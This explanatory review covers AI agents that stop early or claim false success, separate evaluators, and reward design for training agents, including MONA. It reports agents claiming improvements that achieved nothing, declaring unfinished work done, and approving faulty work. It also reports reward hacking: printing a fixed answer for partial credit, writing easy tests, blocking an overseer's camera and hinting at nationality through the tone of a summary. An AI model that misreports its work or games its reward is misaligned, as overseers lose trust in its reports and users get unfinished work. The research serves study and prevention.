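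A separate program calculated that number from whether the page had a clear button, how large it was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent could not access this program, and the researchers tested the separation before every run. They used the same simulated visitors in every cycle of a run, so a rise or fall in sign-ups came from the change to the pages, not from chance.

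They compared three evaluators:

- The agent itself, whose claim that a change was an improvement was enough to keep it.
- A stronger language model, which read the pages, the change and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject a change unless there was evidence for it.
- An outside check, which kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs, which gave 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates, and the sign-ups are averages over three runs. The pages started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

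| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run where the agent judged its own work, it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three cycles by removing steps and adding a clear button. It then added customer praise and an email box, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent rated all six changes as improvements.

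The outside check could not make mistakes, because it decided by the same number that the researchers used to measure success. The stronger model's mistakes are more informative. It could read everything on the pages but could not see how visitors would respond. In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that could be checked on the pages, such as including an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The stronger model made no mistakes there, while half of the changes that the agent kept on its own judgement still achieved nothing.

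The agent also learned from the outside check how many visitors had signed up, which might have helped it choose better changes. When Park and Choi withheld the numbers and told the agent only whether the change was kept, final sign-ups averaged 110.0 instead of 113.0. Rejecting bad changes therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra information.

The researchers call the study a pilot. It used one agent model and three runs per evaluator, and they chose how the simulated visitors would respond. The outside check is only a proxy for what a business wants. It counted removing an email verification step as an improvement because sign-ups rose by 7, but the stronger model had rejected that change because it would let in unverified accounts.

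Park and Choi got the idea for the experiment from a real web service, where an agent had worked for six weeks under a rule that accepted any cycle that produced a new analysis. All 57 evaluated cycles passed, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. After the researchers changed the rule to require real results, the agent switched from analysing to releasing changes. They call the rule a reward function, but it didn't retrain the model. A single case can't establish the cause, but it suggests that the rules around an agent can affect whether it finishes useful work.

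### What developers report

Models sometimes stop early because they estimate that they are running out of context window, the limited amount of text they can take in at once. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that this model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its window was nearly full, even if plenty of room remained. It also consistently underestimated how much room was left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety".

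Instructions to keep going helped only when placed at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Turning on a million-token context window but letting the agent use only 200,000 tokens worked well. The model then behaved normally, which suggests that its estimate of the limit had caused the problem. Cognition gives no figures for how often the model stopped early before or after the change.

Anthropic, which makes the model, saw the same behaviour in its own tests. According to an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to stop it, so engineers had to start a new agent with an empty context window and give it notes on the work so far. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when they used the same harness with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, though the March post says it was "largely" removed.

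Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes new agents that took over a partly built program, saw that earlier agents had made progress, and declared the job done. One remedy is to give each new agent a list that marks every feature as passing or failing.

Agents can also misjudge their own work when they have enough room in their context window. Anthropic reports that agents confidently praised work that a person would find mediocre. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making video games that looked plausible, but characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. The controls worked when a second agent planned the work and a third clicked through the program to look for faults, but this cost more than 20 times as much.

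The agent that looked for faults needed several rounds of adjustment. At first it found real problems, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. Anthropic still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

Separate evaluators have since become a product feature. VentureBeat reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, now has a command that separates doing a task from deciding whether it is complete. The article gives the example of an agent that finished moving a company's code to a new system without compiling several parts of it, and people took days to notice. Park and Choi warn that evaluators built into such tools generally read only the conversation. That is enough if the conversation contains the test results, but not if success depends on something outside it, such as whether customers sign up.

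### Possible causes of early stopping

An agent that stops early may have misjudged its work, believed it was running out of room, or misunderstood the instructions. Its training may also have rewarded stopping, for example by giving partial credit for unfinished work. *BABA-Bench* offers the simpler explanation that agents fail mainly because they don't find a way to reach the required result.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
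|---|---|---|
| Poor self-checking | Show the agent which checks its work fails | It carries on and fixes the faults |
| Context limits | Change the window size the model believes it has, but not the usable room | It stops at a different point |
| Unclear instructions | List exactly what counts as done | It stops early less often |
| Lack of ability | Give the agent the missing steps | It finishes the task |
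| Training reward | Train copies of one model with different rewards | The copies stop at different points |

Cognition's trick with the larger window resembles the second experiment, so context limits probably explain much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, but they explain many of the other cases poorly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found more false successes on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after only a brief look around and had probably used little of their window.

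The evidence for poor self-checking is broader but less direct. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a rule that requires an agent to present evidence before it can stop. Agents started from unfinished work that they could still complete. With the rule, none of 66 runs ended prematurely with an unsupported claim of completion, compared with 40 of 66 under another controller. The paper notes that the improvement has a drawback, and it also measures how often agents continue when the work is already complete. The rule would block an early exit whatever its cause, so the result shows how to prevent premature stopping but provides little evidence of why it happens.

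An agent's written reasoning could provide better evidence, if it reflects what determines the agent's behaviour. An agent that lists ten unfinished stages and then reports that it has completed the task hasn't overlooked those stages. Researchers could also ask the agent to estimate its score just before it stops. If it estimates 1.0 when its true score is 0.85, that would suggest it checks its work poorly. An accurate estimate would suggest that it stopped for another reason.

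Instructions matter, but even clear ones aren't always enough. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises users to say specifically what "done" looks like, so that Claude doesn't stop too soon. In Park and Choi's second task, however, the agent had an exact list of requirements and still described changes as improvements when they had achieved nothing.

Comparing models gives some support to the explanation that training causes early stopping. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early and Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't in the same harness, so the cause must lie at least partly in the model. But the two models may differ in size, training data and ability as well as in reward. The same uncertainty applies to the 13% to 89% range in false successes and to the gap between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K2.7 Code.

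These explanations can be true together. If training rewarded work that merely looked complete, it would have done little to teach a model to look for hidden faults. The first experiment would then show poor self-checking, even though the reward had caused it. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, changing only the reward, and test them on new tasks. To rule out a learning failure, they would also have to check whether, under each reward, stopping early scored higher than finishing.

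## Partial credit or all-or-nothing: rewards for training language-model agents

How the verifier scores unfinished work largely determines whether training gives a language-model agent a reason to stop early. If the agent earns reward for each test its program passes, it can lose more by continuing than it could gain. If it earns reward only for a complete solution, it always has a reason to continue, but on hard tasks it may almost never earn a reward to learn from.

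### How the training works

The agent makes many attempts at a set of tasks, often running dozens or hundreds of commands per attempt. The verifier scores the final result of each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely.

One way to decide which attempts are better is to compare several attempts at the same task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used groups of eight and gave each attempt an advantage of

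(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.4. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. As *SWE-MILE* (2026) points out, scoring only the outcome makes it hard to tell which steps in a failed attempt were useful and which steps in a successful attempt were redundant.

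If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task. Under an all-or-nothing reward, where each attempt succeeds with probability s, this happens with probability (1 − s)^8 + s^8.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

Partial credit lets a training algorithm rank attempts that all fail. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a method that makes command-line tasks harder over 15 rounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 2.5% of the tasks from the last round within four attempts, but its attempts passed 17% of the verifier's checks on average. An all-or-nothing reward would have given almost all of those attempts a zero.

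### The last tenth of the tests

Suppose an agent's program passes 90% of the tests. If the agent continues, it finishes the job with probability p, breaks everything with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. If the reward is the share of tests passed, continuing changes the expected reward by

0.1p − 0.9q

Continuing therefore increases the expected reward only if p is more than nine times q. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of breaking everything would lose 0.04 on average by continuing, so it should stop. Under an all-or-nothing reward, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns p on average, so the agent should continue however small p is.

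Under partial credit, an agent whose program passes a share f of the tests should continue only if p exceeds q × f/(1 − f). The threshold is q at 50%, 3q at 75% and 99q at 99%. At 17%, the average on the hardest tasks above, it is only about a fifth of q. Partial credit therefore gives the strongest reason to stop when the work is nearly done. The false finishes in the legal task occurred at that stage, but the results don't show that partial credit caused them.

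A designer can give partial credit and still make finishing worthwhile. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier version of its reward that gave at most 0.4 for partial progress and 1 for a complete solution.

| Reward | 90% of tests passed | All tests passed | Continuing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.9 | 1 | p > 9q |
| 0.4 × share, or 1 if all pass | 0.36 | 1 | p > 0.56q |
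| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | p > 0 |

The agent can also reduce the risk, q, almost to zero if it saves a copy of the working program before each change and notices when a change breaks something. Continuing then has a higher expected reward than stopping under every rule in the table. Hidden tests make it harder for the agent to notice what it has broken.

An agent that can finish without risk should do so under all three rules. Partial credit makes stopping the better choice only for an agent that might damage its own work, but an agent that learns to stop gets less practice at finishing. The all-or-nothing reward, by contrast, favours continuing even with a 1% chance of finishing and a 90% chance of breaking everything, even if the user would have been content with a program that passes 90% of the tests.

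### T1: counting the checks that pass

Researchers at Tencent and several universities trained an agent, T1, to carry out command-line tasks. Its longest attempts took 300 or more turns. The researchers started from a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters and measured progress on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that they kept out of training.

Their first large run used an all-or-nothing reward. The share of tasks solved rose from 43.8% to 47.2%, still below the 49.4% solved by a copy trained only to imitate successful runs. Many of the tasks they wanted to train on were too hard for the model to complete, so nearly all attempts at them would have earned zero.

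T1's training uses a second network, the critic, instead of comparing attempts at the same task. The critic predicts an attempt's final reward as the attempt proceeds, and the algorithm reinforces actions that lead to more reward than predicted. In trials with a smaller model, the researchers made the critic learn faster, but the agent's reward stayed flat. They concluded that a critic can't reveal partial progress if the reward doesn't count it.

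They therefore changed the reward to

number of checks passed / 20

The new rule rewards the number of checks passed rather than the share because the harder tasks generally have more checks. Passing ten of 20 checks and passing two of four are both 50%, but the first usually takes much more work. Under the new rule, the first earns 0.5 and the second earns 0.1. The median task has four checks, so completing it earns 0.2, while a task with 35 checks can earn 1.75.

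This scale affects how much each task influences training, but not whether the agent should continue a given task. An agent that has passed nine of ten checks can gain 0.05 or lose 0.45, so continuing raises its expected reward only if the probability of the gain, p, is still more than nine times the probability of the loss, q. The discount factor was 1, so delay did not reduce the agent's return.

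The researchers started the new run from the copy that had learned by imitation. The results changed as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks solved | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Medium tasks solved | 58% | 78% |
| Hard tasks solved | 30% | 33% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, average score | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Average turns per attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 31.5 | 94.4 |

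The agent didn't learn to stop early. It took three times as many turns, though this helped little on the hard tasks. On six tasks it failed to solve, it used 164 to 473 turns and ran out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 under different settings. The agent may have kept going because it was usually far from finished in training. Its average reward was about 0.35, or seven checks, and an agent with many checks left to pass has more to gain from continuing.

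The average training reward stopped rising after about 50 steps, at between 0.34 and 0.36. The share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved stayed between 55% and 57% until step 60, then rose to 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. Yang and colleagues infer that the agent came to pass different checks, not simply more of them. If so, it may have completed more tasks without passing more checks overall. The 64.0% figure may be slightly too high because it is the best result among versions tested every ten steps.

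The improvement can't be credited to the reward alone because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the all-or-nothing run also used different tasks, a different starting model and a less stable training method. The choice of tasks may matter too, because a run with the new reward on a larger, unfiltered set of tasks reached only 59.9%.

They also tried the new reward with group comparisons instead of a critic. The agent solved 51.7% of the tasks after both 10 and 20 steps, and its training reward did not trend upward. They argue that on hard tasks every attempt in a group often fails, and that repeating a task leaves less computing time for others.

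### Partial credit that a single broken feature cancels

Mehta and colleagues did get good results from group comparisons with partial credit. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, the model that stopped at 0.92 on the database task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. The 1,700 training tasks came from their company, Surge AI, and 1,000 of them required the agent to change an existing program. In those 1,000, the reward was the share of tests for the new features that passed, or zero if the agent broke any existing feature that had a test.

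An attempt that passes three of 12 new tests earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and fails one of 100 tests of existing features earns 0. This rule makes q larger, because failing a single test of existing features is enough to lose the whole reward. We might therefore expect an agent that already passes most of its new tests to learn to stop.

The trained agent instead finished more of its work. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that involve adding features to programs, it solved 43.4%, up from 26.5% for the original model in the researchers' own test. (The original model scores 31.0% on the public leaderboard.) On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, it solved five of 20 tasks, compared with one for the original model.

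The original model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the new tests, so p would have had to exceed about 6q for continuing to raise the expected reward. But 84% of the failed attempts broke no existing feature that had a test, which suggests that q was often small.

In one task with 20 requirements, the original model put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 new tests. Correcting this one mistake would have added 0.117 to the reward. The trained agent put both functions in the right place and passed every test.

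The researchers attribute such improvements partly to partial credit, which penalises each missing requirement. In training, the agent couldn't see the tests for the new features, so it also had to learn to check its own work. These explanations are plausible, but the examples come from tasks that only the trained agent solved. The researchers also ran each agent only once per benchmark. They didn't compare their reward with an all-or-nothing one, so training on the same tasks with an all-or-nothing reward might also have taught the agent to finish.

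### Penalties for length, turns and time

Like other step penalties, a per-turn penalty can make stopping early the better choice. Suppose each turn subtracts 0.001 from the reward. Under partial credit, the last 10% of the tests add 0.1, so an agent that needs more than 100 turns to pass them does better by stopping, even if it is certain to finish. Under an all-or-nothing reward, finishing is worth up to 1,000 turns. Under T1's reward, one more check is worth up to 50 turns.

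In practice, a penalty may not shorten attempts at all. Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably in experiments with a smaller model, and they tried several ways to limit it through the reward. When they added a length penalty, the number of turns grew beyond 50 without levelling off. They left such terms out of the final run, where the average number of turns rose during training from about 10 to 21 and then stayed there. This one failure is weak evidence against penalties in general, especially since the penalty had the opposite of its intended effect.

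Attempts at a task can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to the reward. In another of their runs, 98.3% of the agent's efforts to summarise its earlier work in full failed because of a wrong setting. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated it, so the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30 and more attempts ran out of time. A length penalty would not have fixed the memory problem.

Agents can learn to do more complete work in fewer steps without a penalty for length. After the training at Surge AI, the median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, a harder set of command-line tasks. The reward did not depend on length, and the researchers excluded from training any attempt that hit a length limit, so those attempts were neither rewarded nor penalized.

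*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* trained a 27-billion-parameter model with partial credit and some additional shaping. The model's average attempt grew from about 20 turns to more than 30 during training, and the share of tasks it solved on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 41.2% to 49.4%. These runs differ in too many ways to show what determines the length of attempts, but they show that length is not a reliable sign of quality.

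The way researchers collect attempts can also favour short ones. To save time, the T1 system started about 560 attempts at each training step, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. In one step the researchers examined, it cancelled 48 of 561. The cancelled attempts earned no penalty, but they came mostly from the hardest kinds of task, so the agent got less practice at the tasks where persistence matters most.

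### Rewards for intermediate steps

Partial credit encourages reward hacking when an agent can earn it without making progress. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write programs. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model often wrote what it called a draft, which ignored the problem and printed a fixed answer such as "0". The trained model scored lower on complete solutions than a comparison model built from the same base.

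Printing "0" almost always earns 0.2. Suppose that a genuine attempt is correct with probability s and crashes with probability c. It earns

s + 0.2 × (1 − s − c)

on average, which is more than 0.2 only if s is more than a quarter of c. A model that solves 5% of the problems and crashes on 30% earns 0.18, so it does better by printing "0". A model that solves 20% and crashes on 30% earns 0.30 and should try. Since a correct program earns the most, this is a learning failure that the reward encourages, like the repeated deaths in Road Runner.

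Designers can make partial credit much smaller than the reward for finishing. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes agents that write programs to train other models. A program that fails earns −10, plus 0.1 for each step it completes, such as loading the data. Suppose there are ten steps and a working program earns 0.8. An agent that has completed nine steps has −9.1, so it gains 9.9 by finishing and loses 0.9 by breaking all nine steps. Continuing therefore raises its expected reward if its chance of finishing is more than about 0.09 times its chance of breaking them.

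The verifier in that system recognises completed steps by the messages the program prints, so an agent could print the messages without doing the steps. To prevent this, a separate copy of the language model inserts the print commands.

*SWE-MILE* describes two other safeguards. G-RA rewards well-formed commands only if the final result scores above a threshold, so an agent can't collect these rewards in an attempt that fails badly. GraphGPO combines several attempts into a map of the states they reached and gives each step credit for reducing the distance to a successful state. If it also penalizes steps that increase the distance, going back and forth earns no net reward, as with the bicycle's corrected reward.

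The share of tests passed may also be a poor measure of progress, because tests differ in difficulty. If many tests check the same easy feature, an agent can earn most of the reward from that feature alone. In the task with 137 tests, one of 20 requirements accounted for 12% of the reward. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that rewarding the share of tests passed introduces a "cardinality bias" that misguides training, and proposes weighting the tests.

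Another approach scores an attempt before it ends. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict the final reward from the early part of a coding attempt. Agents trained this way scored 1.9 percentage points higher than agents trained on complete attempts, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. Like the rewards learned from human judgement, a prediction of success can favour work that only looks promising, but the higher score suggests that this did little harm here.

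### Training one step at a time

An agent that learns from the total reward of an attempt can use its early actions to make later rewards easier to earn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes this incentive. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Training ignores all rewards for later actions, equivalent to a discount factor of 0, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

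An agent trained this way, like the chat models scored one reply at a time, has no incentive to stay close to success without finishing. If an overseer values a nearly finished state at 0.9 and a finished one at 1, the agent finishes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method produces an optimal policy if the overseer's estimates equal the true value of each next state under an optimal policy.

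In their main experiment with a coding task, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. There were 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and the researchers trained ten agents with each method. The rewards were:

- 0.1 × the quality of the tests, which another language model scored from 0 to 1. It judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem.
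- The share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, such as ten tests with the same answer. Their programs passed these tests but did badly on independent ones. Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the independent tests.

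An example with invented pass rates shows why. Suppose an agent's program passes 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set, and both sets get full marks for quality. Without the length penalty, the test-writing step is worth the following in each kind of training.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
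| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Even if the language model had given the easy tests no marks, they would have earned 1.0 in ordinary training, more than the thorough ones. In this example, MONA removes the extra reward for easy tests but doesn't favour thorough ones.

The length penalty probably made easy tests even more attractive in ordinary training, because a very short program can pass them all. Typical programs lost between 0.2 and 1.0 to the penalty, up to the whole reward for passing the tests. A 300-character program that passes every test earns 0.4, the same as a 50-character program that passes half of them.

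The experiment was also somewhat artificial. Gemini had already learned to solve such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this changed how it explored and learned.

### When a longer horizon causes the failure

A second experiment varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. On a small grid, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't put a box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then put both in the hole. The second box adds 1 to the reward, and the extra steps subtract at most 0.5 because an episode has at most 50 steps.

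With accurate approval from the overseer, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, agents with a very short horizon failed to finish the task more often. Agents with a somewhat longer horizon did well, but those with a still longer one again blocked the camera. Under the same reward function, a longer horizon can therefore help agents finish the task, but extending it further can cause reward hacking.

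The relationship isn't always this regular. Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small task in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead.

MONA limits performance, because an agent trained this way can't learn a good plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move in the board game Go that top players first took for a blunder when the program AlphaGo played it. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought monitoring and correcting the reward would probably be enough.

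The overseer also has to judge a step without seeing its results. In a third experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. When the researchers based the overseer's approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary.

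MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could read its tests and write a program that just returns the expected answers. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which could mean hundreds of judgements for one attempt at a long command-line task.

Agents such as T1 are trained over the whole attempt, so their early actions can affect how the verifier scores the final result. T1's verifier runs in the environment the agent controls, and nothing checks for tampering while it runs. Yang and colleagues rely instead on filtering out easily exploited tasks beforehand, and they suggest protecting the test files from changes as a next step.
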